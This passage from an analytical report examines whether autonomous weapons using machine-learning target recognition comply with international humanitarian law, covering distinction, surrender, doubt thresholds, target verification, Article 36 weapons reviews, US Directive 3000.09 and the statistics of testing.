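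### Frozen classifiers

A frozen classifier gives the same output for the same image every time, unless its designers have added randomness. But users may still be unable to predict its output for an image unlike any in the tests.

The ICRC's argument concerns weapons that prevent users from predicting their output. An untested frozen classifier usually doesn't do this, because testers could still find out how it behaves. Suppose two armies buy the same munition. One tests it for a year over steppe in all seasons, and the other doesn't test it at all. If the second army launches it where civilians might be, the launch is indiscriminate, because its commanders do not know what could trigger a strike. But the munitions are identical, so the second army's can hardly be indiscriminate by nature if the first army's is not.

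The opacity argument therefore restricts where an army may send most frozen classifiers. *Algorithmic fog of war* gives the example of Guardium, a ground robot that Israel used autonomously only along the border with Gaza, an area that was well mapped and changed relatively little.

Some frozen classifiers could still be indiscriminate by nature under this argument. A classifier might have a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent in one village and 30 per cent in the next, with no difference between the villages that testers could identify in advance. Results from the first village would not help a commander predict the rate in the second. If an army bought a weapon with this classifier to search villages, commanders could not predict the rate in any expected use, and the weapon would be indiscriminate by nature. Shaya's result on new terrain makes such a classifier conceivable, although that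 result came from a harder recognition task.

### Classifiers that learn after activation

If a classifier changes its own internal numbers during use, the version used in a strike is not the one engineers tested. At least a few of the experts in Stockholm considered such weapons indiscriminate by nature "regardless of how the AWS is used". Lundgren and Wood doubt that these weapons could be properly tested, which supports this view. Colijn and Podar argue, from scenarios rather than experiments, that self-adapting systems may change beyond what operators can monitor, and that evaluations cannot measure a behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

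A few of the experts disagreed, and thought that learning algorithms could make a weapon more reliable if the capability had been tested and reviewed before deployment. The argument for this view is that a frozen classifier gets worse as the war changes, for example when an army adopts new uniforms. A classifier that adjusted to snow or a new kind of camouflage might keep its error rate low. The US military research agency DARPA and the US Army have funded work of this kind, including *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), a dataset for detecting errors and adapting models in use.

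A munition that learns in flight would have to learn from its own labels, because nobody is there to correct them. If it mistakes a tractor for a tank and then adjusts itself to recognise similar objects, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. The finding that estimates based on a detector's own outputs are too optimistic under distribution shift suggests that the munition could not reliably detect this problem.

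Testers would also have to approve a learning procedure instead of a finished classifier, and show that whatever the weapon learned in any expected setting would stay within limits. This is possible if the limits are tight. For example, engineers could let a munition raise its confidence threshold during flight but never lower it or change anything else. It might miss more tanks, but it could not attack anything that the tested version would have spared, so the minority view is right about systems like this.

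The defence that a weapon can be confined to lawful settings is much weaker if the weapon keeps learning after activation and its target profile may drift. In principle an army could confine even that weapon to a stretch of sea without civilian ships, which would be a lawful use. But an army buys such a weapon because it expects conditions to vary in ways that its engineers cannot anticipate. On land this usually means places where civilians are also present. If those are the only expected uses, the weapon is unlawful even under the ICRC's lenient 2022 wording. The opacity argument fits this kind of learned weapon better than any other.

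### Swarms

The ICRC warns that complex swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, may show emergent behaviour, which nobody could predict from a single drone. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning "would likely be indiscriminate by nature".

Coordination between drones can multiply errors. Suppose that each drone attacks when its classifier's score for "tank" reaches 0.9, but that a report of a tank from a neighbouring drone lowers the threshold to 0.6. A single false report could then send several drones after civilian lorries that each of them would have ignored alone. Testers could not predict this from one drone's false positive rate, even if they measured it accurately. They also could not test every situation. If each of 20 drones can be in one of three modes, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of modes, without counting differences in what is on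 the ground.

However, coordination need not affect what counts as a target. Drones might coordinate only by dividing up an area so that no two search the same field, while each applies the same frozen classifier at the same threshold. The swarm then makes roughly the mistakes its members would make separately, though perhaps faster. A large number of combinations is not decisive either, since testers must rely on samples even for a single classifier, which they can never show every possible image.

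The ICRC's conclusion is therefore too broad if it covers every swarm that uses machine learning. It is convincing for swarms intended for use near civilians, if the drones change one another's targeting and testers cannot put a limit on the result. If such a swarm also learned during the mission, it would have the added problem of a drifting target profile.

The stricter 2025 wording would extend the argument much further. A frozen classifier would be indiscriminate by nature if its normal uses included even one type of terrain where nobody could predict its errors, unless the army excluded that terrain. Such exclusions are harder to make for a system with open-ended learning, because an army that did not know how the target profile would change could not say which places to exclude.

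## Whether statistical classification satisfies distinction

Suppose commanders can predict a frozen classifier's errors everywhere they intend to use it, so its opacity is no longer the difficulty. Some critics would still deny that a weapon with this classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians, because they think distinguishing in the legal sense requires more than matching sensor data to a learned pattern.

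The basic rule, Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, requires the parties to a conflict to "at all times distinguish" what is civilian from what is military. This is difficult with vehicles mainly when soldiers borrow civilian ones, but it is difficult with people much more often, because the law may protect someone on account of what they are doing, what they have just done or whether they are conscious.

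### The judgement argument

In 2010 Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote that no robot or AI system had "the necessary properties to enable discrimination between combatants and civilians". Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not "sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians", and by 2016 it wrote of "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which quotes all three passages, also counts Elliot Winter's 2020 article in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* among the critical literature, but cites the same article as evidence that machines can recognise uniforms.

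These claims are about what machines can do, so better machines could refute them. Other critics make arguments that do not depend on performance. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites two further versions. Lieblich and Benvenisti hold that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law obliges attackers to exercise discretion, which an automated system cannot do. Soltanzadeh holds that respect for legal norms is an obligation that people logically cannot delegate to a machine, whatever it can know.

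One argument is that statistical classification cannot satisfy distinction. "Civilian" and "combatant" are legal statuses, and nobody can read them directly off a person's appearance. To decide on someone's status or conduct, an attacker has to weigh what they see against the place, the time and the likely reasons for the person's behaviour. A classifier computes only how closely an image resembles labelled examples. On this argument, even a classifier that labelled everyone correctly would fall short, because the law requires a judgement and the classifier does not make one.

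The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks but maintains that the decision whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". In its view, a person's status depends on context and on values that no numerical formula captures.

### The reply

The judgement argument assumes that the weapon must itself distinguish civilians from combatants. Wood rejects this in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Rifles, grenades and bombs do not make that distinction, and the law does not require them to, because it imposes its duties on the people who fight. Those people can respect distinction by choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon.

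Schmitt's *A Reply to the Critics*, a 2013 response to Human Rights Watch, pointed out that pilots often fire at aircraft beyond visual range. They cannot assess anyone's intentions from a radar track, yet nobody has seriously argued that their missiles are unlawful in themselves. Schmitt also doubted that human perception is always better than a machine's. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Human Rights Watch had argued that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians, but Schmitt replied that emotions have also driven people to atrocities, as in Rwanda and Darfur.

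*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the claim that machines can never comply with humanitarian law because they lack human understanding and compassion. The article prompted a symposium in 2025. Schwarz and Renic criticised the article in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), and Heller answered the critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

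To test the judgement argument, suppose a classifier's labels always matched the verdict of a careful lawyer who knew all the facts. A weapon using it would never attack a protected person. If its use still violated distinction, the rule would be protecting something other than civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight, and nothing in Article 48 suggests that. The remaining objection, that a machine should not decide who dies, may be a good moral one or a reason for a new treaty, but it is hard to find in the existing rule on distinction.

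The reply also has a weakness, because its comparison with a rifle fails after launch. A person who fires a rifle has chosen whom to shoot. When an autonomous weapon searches an area where soldiers and civilians mix, only the classifier distinguishes between them. A commander who relies on the classifier can satisfy distinction only if the pattern it has learned corresponds closely enough to the legally relevant facts.

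Sari compares two Israeli weapons to show how the correspondence between the features a weapon detects and the facts that matter in law varies. The Harpy is a loitering munition that orbits over an area, compares any radar signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar switches off, the Harpy aborts the attack. The signal it detects defines its category of target. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that uses deep learning to recognise targets in camera images. Pilots normally assign a target to each bomb, but Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches for several types of target. Its learned features would only be proxies for the legally relevant facts, so its reliability would depend on how good those proxies were. Soldiers also rely on proxies, such as uniforms.

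### A uniform and a pair of raised hands

An army may attack a uniformed enemy soldier because of the soldier's status, whether the soldier is shooting, cooking or asleep. The main exceptions are medical personnel, chaplains and soldiers who are hors de combat. Wood argues that machines can already recognise enemy uniforms about as well as a soldier in a similar position, citing two works from 2016 and 2020.

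Recognising a uniform comes close to what the law requires, but some people in uniform are protected. A medic may wear the same uniform as other soldiers, with a red cross on an armband. Suppose a thermal camera has 640 pixels across a field of view of 40 degrees. At 100 metres each pixel covers about 11 centimetres, so a cross 10 centimetres wide is about one pixel wide in the image. At 20 metres it is about four pixels wide, but a thermal camera records heat, not colour, and may not show the cross at all. In that case a better classifier would not help, because the sensor has not recorded the cross.

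Surrender presents a different problem, because the protection depends on what the soldier does. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Some critics argue that a machine would have to attribute mental states to recognise this. Wood replies that the attacker does not have to guess at hidden intentions, because the person surrendering must make them clear. The ICRC's 1987 commentary gives examples of how to do so, such as laying down arms and raising both hands, showing a white flag or calling out. A machine can in principle detect all of these, and according to press reports from 2015, some South Korean point-defence guns could already recognise several signs of surrender.

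A gesture of surrender has to be visible to the weapon's sensor. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, treats perception as one reason why recognising surrender is hard for robots. Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon without this ability may still be ethical to use if the target has only a short time to surrender between launch and impact, much as nobody can surrender to an artillery shell in flight. A munition that circles for an hour gives soldiers time to notice it and put down their rifles, and Sparrow expects its use to remain controversial until it can reliably recognise surrender.

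Designers can make errors about surrender less dangerous than other errors. If a weapon mistakes a fighting soldier for a surrendering one, the army loses a target, but the opposite mistake kills a protected person. Engineers could program the weapon to hold fire whenever it detects raised hands and no rifle, even with low confidence. Enemy soldiers might exploit this by pretending to surrender, although the law forbids that as perfidy.

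Sharkey's 2010 sentence no longer describes machines in general. By 2026, general-purpose AI models could describe what the people in a photograph were doing, including whether someone had raised their hands. The task is harder for a small munition. Its onboard computer has far less capacity than a headquarters can use, as Sari notes, and its images may be thermal, blurred by movement or obscured by smoke. No published test appears to have measured how often a fielded weapon recognises surrender under those conditions. In the 2026 tests on vehicles, ready-made detectors did badly on unfamiliar military footage, so good performance on photographs may not carry over.

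### An unconscious soldier and an armed civilian

Article 41 also protects soldiers whom wounds or sickness have left unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves. An unconscious soldier cannot gesture, and from above, a motionless figure in uniform might be unconscious, dead, asleep or lying in wait to shoot. The law protects an unconscious soldier from attack, but not one who is asleep or lying in wait. A soldier who keeps fighting is not protected, even if severely wounded.

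The attacker does not have to be right in every case. The protocol protects a person who is recognised, or "should be recognized", as hors de combat in the circumstances. Wood stresses that this depends on what the attacker could reasonably know, so the law requires more of an infantryman in a trench than of a pilot overhead. A drone hovering five metres above a wounded soldier is in a situation closer to the infantryman's. If its camera records clear signs of incapacity, the army that sent it can no longer rely on the argument that remote attackers cannot see the wounded.

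Judging the context could help here without anyone having to infer what a person is thinking. A soldier who saw a shell land on a position ten minutes earlier would guess that the people lying there were wounded. A classifier that receives one image at a time would not have this information, though engineers could build a system that did. Armies can also reduce the need for recognition. Wood suggests using a weapon for a single strike, so that it cannot return to kill the people it has just wounded. This does not protect people wounded in an earlier attack, but it does help with Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

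The judgement argument is strongest for a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected persons or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to do so in support of one party and to the detriment of another. This last condition concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. A farmer firing at a thief may look exactly like one firing at a patrol, so an attacker has to infer the purpose from the circumstances, which an image may not show.

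Wood proposes replacing the legal test with a narrower one based on visible conduct. The weapon would attack only people who are armed and using their weapons in a way that makes them lawful targets, for example by aiming at friendly troops. It would treat everyone else as a civilian. It would therefore not attack lookouts, people carrying supplies to combat units or people who direct mortar fire by telephone, though all of them can be taking a direct part in hostilities. Sparing them is lawful, since an army never has to attack everyone it may attack.

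The narrower test does not remove the problem of rare targets. Suppose that sensors over a town observe 10,000 people in a day, of whom 10 aim at friendly troops. The classifier flags nine of the 10 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, perhaps because they are carrying tools. Those wrongly flagged number about 10, so more than half the people it flags are civilians. A human observer might do no better, as the killing of the girl cutting grass in Kunar showed. But an observer who is unsure can wait or ask, while the weapon can do so only if somebody has designed it to.

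### How much doubt stops an attack

Under Article 50(1), a person must be considered a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, and Sari collects several answers to that question.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary, 1987 | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information |
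| France and Spain | The attacker needs "reasonable certainty" |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | Only "substantial doubt" triggers the presumption |
| United States | The attacker needs an honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" |

These standards lead to very different results if engineers turn them into numbers. The weapon described earlier flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones. On average, more than half of its strikes are correct if there are fewer than 47.5 civilian vehicles for every military one, so it could meet a "more likely than not" standard in fairly heavy civilian traffic. If "reasonable certainty" meant 95 per cent, there could be no more than 2.5 civilian vehicles for every military one. No state has endorsed the 95 per cent figure, and an average over many strikes does not measure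 the doubt about a particular vehicle.

In a 2025 book on legal reviews, which Sari cites, Damian Copeland argues that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" refer to human thought, so a state may insist that people apply the rules that use them. Sari answers that the presumption of civilian status specifies what must happen when the information is too weak, not who must apply it. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, as the rule requires. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the judgement of the people who set it. Schmitt reached a similar view in 2013, though he accepted that human reasonableness would be difficult to translate into an algorithm. He wrote that using the weapon would violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks if operators let it attack despite an unreasonable amount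 of doubt.

A threshold fixed at the factory would not be adequate. Schmitt thought that attackers may accept more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a calm area, and Sari accepts that the required certainty varies with the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. The commander would therefore have to choose the threshold for each mission.

Sari's answer also assumes that the score reflects doubt. But the classifier described earlier divides a total of one among the classes it was trained on, so it can give a high score to an object unlike any in its training data. An unfamiliar vehicle may make a soldier hesitate, but the classifier may give it 0.99 for "tank", and the presumption then has no effect because the score indicates no doubt. The reply to Copeland is therefore convincing only for weapons that can also detect unfamiliar inputs and hold fire.

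### Who verifies the target

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone planning an attack or deciding on one must take every feasible step to check that its targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target is a military objective in law
- confirming that the person or object about to be struck is the one to which the other steps relate

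The duty of distinction concerns the particular person or object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives is not enough, because the object in front of the sensor may be a lorry. Sari supports this reading with court decisions. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the ICTY judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept as a defence the claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, the judges refused to treat the character of a zone as proof that the people attacked there were lawful targets.

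Sari concludes that when a weapon chooses its own target, nobody can finish verifying that target at launch, because there is no specific object to verify yet. The operator decides in advance which categories are military objectives and how certain a match must be. The weapon then gathers information, checks its reliability and confirms the match. The ICRC wants users to make every legal assessment before activation. Sari thinks this position implies that no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

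The ICRC might be able to answer this objection where a commander knows enough about the area. If the only tanks on a closed road during the next 20 minutes will be the enemy's, the commander has arguably verified all of them, although nobody has yet seen the one that the munition will hit, because the commander relied on knowledge of particular vehicles in a particular place and not on an abstract category. In a town, nobody knows that much, so verification must depend partly on the classifier, and Sari's account of the duty is more realistic.

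Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. The conference that drafted the protocol chose this wording after rejecting a version that would have obliged them to "ensure" that they had identified their objectives correctly, so a wrong strike does not prove a breach. But Sari argues that if people could verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires their involvement, other things being equal. Speed may justify leaving them out if the military disadvantage of involving them would far outweigh the added protection for civilians.

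The exception for infeasible checks could become too generous. An army could buy munitions without a video link, which would make it infeasible for anyone to check a target, and then cite that purchase as its reason for not checking. Sari cites a useful limit from the lawyer William Boothby, who says that if a crewed mission could fulfil the duty and an autonomous one could not, the army should send the crew. Schmitt likewise holds that an army must use other sensors, such as a reconnaissance drone, if they would measurably improve identification and their use is militarily feasible.

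Verifying that a target is a military objective has to come before weighing civilian harm, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on such objectives. Sari describes three ways to handle proportionality after launch. The weapon can send its information back to a person, apply the rule itself or break off the attack when it detects a risk to civilians or their property. Sending the information back slows the attack, and today's AI lacks the judgement to apply the rule well. Breaking off makes the fewest technical demands but spares many lawful targets.

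### What a misclassified civilian is in law

If an army verifies its targets as far as it can and the weapon still kills a civilian whom its classifier labelled a soldier, lawyers could treat the death as an excusable mistake, as incidental harm to be weighed in advance, or as the result of an attack on a civilian.

The law excuses reasonable mistakes. In the *Karadžić* case, the appeal judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. This standard suits a soldier who fires at a silhouette, but it fits less easily when a commander knows from the test report that the classifier will flag about one cleaner in three as a target. The commander has no false belief about any particular cleaner, but has accepted a rate of error.

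An attack is not unlawful merely because the commander knows that errors will happen. Commanders who order night raids know that soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person, and such raids are lawful. Whether the errors make an attack unlawful depends on how often they happen, how much the commander knows about their cause and whether the army could have prevented them. If an army learns that its classifier mistakes mops for rifles and uses the same version again, it is much harder to call the next killing of a cleaner a mistake.

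Wood prefers to treat the expected errors as incidental harm. In the example of the enemy headquarters, the commander directs the drone at the command centre, which is a military objective, and expects it to kill three to five civilians by mistake. Wood argues that a machine is not an agent and so cannot carry out an attack. It executes a process that the commander started, and the commander's target is the command centre. The expected civilian deaths then go into the proportionality calculation, as they would for a bomb.

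This has the practical advantage of making commanders estimate wrongful strikes before launch instead of explaining them afterwards. But it stretches the word "incidental", because civilians near a bombed headquarters die from violence aimed at something else, whereas the drone aims at the cleaner. If the machine only carries out the commander's act, as Wood says, then its choice of target is also the commander's, and the commander's act included shooting at a cleaner. The ICRC's view that each selection and engagement is a separate attack also makes the cleaner the target of an attack.

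Wood's approach would also permit too much. The example assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. Suppose that the building holds one general and 20 secretaries, and that the drone mistakes every telephone for a pistol. It could kill all 21 people within Wood's limit, although 20 of its 21 strikes would be wrong. Wood could answer that a lawful bomb would have killed the same people. But distinction limits whom an attacker may select, even if the death toll is the same. If soldiers entered the building with orders to shoot anyone holding a telephone, nobody would defend the order on the ground that a bomb would have been lawful.

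The third possibility, treating a misidentification as an attack on a civilian, is too harsh in most cases. Article 51(2) forbids making civilians the object of attack, and the crime of doing so requires intent. A commander who launches a well-tested weapon at soldiers in a trench does not intend to attack the one farmer it misidentifies. Intent becomes plausible when the commander knows that most of the people the weapon selects will be civilians and launches it anyway. In the Zagreb case, the ICTY judges inferred intent partly from Martić's knowledge that the rockets could not hit specific targets.

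A launch that the commander knows will produce many wrong strikes is best described as an indiscriminate attack, which falls between an excusable error and a deliberate attack on civilians. The law sets no minimum precision, but the states' standards of doubt suggest one. If a person whom the weapon flags is more likely to be a civilian than a soldier, the attacker fails Norway's standard and could hardly claim the reasonable certainty, good-faith belief or absence of substantial doubt that the other standards require. An expected precision below one half should therefore rule out a launch under every standard in the table. A launch that passes this minimum may still be unlawful, because stricter standards and the duty to take precautions also apply.

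The weapon over the town falls just below that minimum, with nine correct labels and about ten wrong ones. If an army bought it only to attack armed civilians in towns like this one, and nobody checked its choices, every expected use would be indiscriminate, so the weapon would be indiscriminate by nature. Schmitt accepts the same conclusion for an anti-personnel weapon that is meant for cities and cannot tell civilians from combatants. A munition with the same classifier would not be unlawful for that reason if the army could confine it to a trench line without civilians, although soldiers there could still surrender or lose consciousness.

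## How states review weapons that use learned recognition

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons in advance. This weapons review lets lawyers apply the ban on indiscriminate weapons while engineers can still change the design. An army considering the weapon in the last example for use over a town should learn before buying it that launching it there would never be lawful.

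### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the protocol applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds it, would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use.

The duty to review a weapon falls on the state, not the manufacturer. A state that buys a foreign drone has to review it even if the seller has already done so, because the two may have joined different treaties. The CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 target-seeking submunitions, could pass a review in the United States but would fail one in Britain, which has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A weapon also counts as new if it is new to the state acquiring it, however long other armies have had it.

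The early stages matter more for a learned classifier than for a shell. If developers collect training images in one province in summer, the classifier may do badly elsewhere. A lawyer who first sees the weapon shortly before purchase can then only restrict or reject it. A lawyer consulted at the study stage can ask where the army means to use the weapon and which civilian vehicles drive there, so that the developers can collect pictures of those vehicles.

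The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews advises lawyers to check specific bans first and then the general rules, but Article 36 prescribes no method. It does not require a state to set up a review body, publish its findings or show them to anyone else.

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty also binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States and Israel. The ICRC's guide says it arguably does, because a state can't be sure of avoiding illegal weapons unless it checks them. But none of the 161 rules in the ICRC's own study of customary law requires a review. By the usual estimates, only about twenty states are publicly known to have a regular review procedure, although the protocol has more than 170 parties. Other states may review weapons without announcing it, but secret practice is poor evidence of a custom. The safer conclusion is that custom does not yet clearly require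 a formal review. A state that skips one still takes a legal risk, since launching an untested classifier near civilians can be an indiscriminate attack whether or not the state had a duty to review it.

It is also unclear how far the duty covers software that only advises. Article 36 refers to a "means or method of warfare", and a program that draws boxes on an operator's screen does not fire a weapon. A state could reasonably review the program anyway, because its classifier might later control a fuse.

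### What states disclose

| State | Party to Additional Protocol I | Who reviews | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Lawyers of the armed services, plus senior officials for some autonomous weapons | Detailed rules and a few older reviews |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Military lawyers | A description of the procedure |
| Australia | Yes | Lawyers in the defence department | A description of the procedure |
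| Netherlands | Yes | An advisory committee of lawyers and military experts | An outline |
| Israel | No | Military lawyers | Very little |
| China | Yes | Unclear | General statements at the CCW talks |

Britain's defence ministry published an account of its weapons review procedure in 2016. Lawyers from the three armed services review a weapon at several points during procurement, but the ministry does not release the reviews. Australia described its process to the CCW talks in 2018 and later presented reviews as one of a series of controls running from design to use. The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper in 2017 that encouraged states to share their methods. China told the talks that national reviews have some value, but it does not appear to have published a procedure.

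American lawyers have released a few complete reviews, including one of a combat shotgun in 1997. These concern ordinary guns and ammunition, and the main question was whether the weapons caused unnecessarily severe injuries. No state appears to have published a review of a weapon with learned recognition, or announced that it rejected one as indiscriminate by nature.

The lack of published rejections could mean that reviews work, because engineers correct a weapon when a lawyer objects and no formal refusal is needed. It could also mean that reviewers approve whatever the army wants. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the reviews, or at least figures for how often lawyers demanded changes.

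### The American directive on autonomy

The most detailed public rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It adds a policy review by senior officials to the legal review that every new American weapon undergoes. The directive only requires approvals for certain weapons, though Lawfare notes a "widespread misperception" that it bans them.

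In the United States, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Lawyers complete a preliminary legal review for the first approval and a full review for the second.

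Weapons exempt from the senior review include operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from incoming missiles or other objects, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", a term the 2023 text defines. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the directive's most significant clarification (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

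The definition would divide the earlier tank case in two. A munition sent after the column that the reconnaissance drone had found could count as semi-autonomous, and so avoid the senior review, if the army's tactics made it likely that the munition would encounter no other targets. The same munition sent to find any T-72 in the district would be autonomous, even though its classifier and error rate would be identical. The directive separates weapons by how much the operator knows about the target. This makes sense, but a semi-autonomous munition with a poor classifier can also do harm if the column has turned off the road.

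Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that someone will monitor changes in the environment and in the data the weapon receives. Weapons must also finish their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. Scharre points out that the Pentagon therefore cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and geography. The ICRC wants similar but much tighter limits.

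The directive sets no error rate but requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated. The 2012 version used the firmer word "ensure". Under the directive's definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. One under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but no such threshold appears to be public. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

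The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the old text the approving officials requested a waiver together, but the 2023 text lets any one of them request it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the waiver and the ambiguity of key terms, but welcomed the added design constraints and review requirements. Separate directives require a legal review, so a waiver should not remove that duty, but the senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the review was complete. Congress has since passed a provision titled "Notification of waivers", which also covers legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

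It is unclear how often officials have used the senior review process. Lawfare quotes a 2019 congressional report, published seven years after the directive first appeared, which stated that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When reporters asked after the 2023 rewrite, the Pentagon did not disclose whether it had reviewed any weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

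### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards, to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as ordering faster adoption of AI and reversing several earlier oversight requirements. The 90 days ran out in the first week of September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted. No new text appears to have become public by November, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to American practice.

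Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, objected in a letter to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and of allies withdrawing permission to use their bases or airspace after an incident. An enemy might provoke such an incident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon.

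A new Pentagon policy requires companies to let the department put their AI models to "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This makes the legal review more important, because the department's own lawyers then decide what the contracts allow. Draft bills before Congress in mid-2026 would have turned some of the directive's testing rules into law, but it was uncertain whether they would pass.

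### How many trials are enough

Proving that an error is rare takes many trials, and the formula used earlier for 6,000 vehicles shows how many. Testers who have seen no errors in n independent trials can ask for the highest false positive rate p at which such a clean result would still have had a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without an error, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. To claim 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 such trials. The 95 per cent confidence means that the method sets the bound too low in no more than one test in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this weapon's error rate is below the bound.

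Every error raises the bound.

| Errors seen | Upper bound after 300 trials | Upper bound after 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

A rule that a weapon must pass 300 trials without an error would also reject many good weapons. One with a true error rate of 0.3 per cent, well under the 1 per cent limit, would have about a 59 per cent chance of failing. The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few errors, but that costs more.

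Developers can also pass by repeating the test. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 vehicles without an error. If developers respond to each failure with changes that don't help and then test on 300 new vehicles, up to five tests in all, the chance of at least one clean run is about 22 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the successful test would be misled, so the file has to include the failures. Reusing the same 300 vehicles would be worse, because developers could train the software to correct its mistakes on those vehicles without improving it on others.

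The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 trials are ten pictures each of 30 vehicles, and the results for two pictures of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, which gives about 55. The bound after a test with no errors is then about 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

An average error rate can also hide a high error rate for one category of vehicle. If 6 per cent of the vehicles in the test are tractors, as in the earlier example, 300 trials include only 18 tractors. Even if the classifier gets all 18 right, the testers can conclude only that it flags fewer than about 15 per cent of tractors as targets. A reviewer who worries about farmers needs a test with 300 tractors, and 300 of every other category that might resemble a target, such as buses and ambulances.

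These bounds do not hold if the trials do not resemble combat, no matter how many are run, as the M85 bomblet showed. Testers can cheaply show a classifier thousands of recorded images, but they also need live flights with smoke, jamming and people trying to fool the classifier, and an army can afford far fewer of those.

### A review of one loitering munition

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to buy a loitering munition that finds and attacks tanks. The army has a military lawyer and an engineer review the weapon. Its request lists three settings: open steppe, the farmland next to it and the towns behind the front.

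The reviewers begin with the treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons. The munition carries one warhead, so the cluster convention does not apply. But the manufacturer offers a mode in which the munition lands beside a road, switches its engine off and waits for a vehicle. In that mode it would probably be a mine under Amended Protocol II, which covers munitions placed on the ground that explode when a vehicle comes near, so the army drops the mode.

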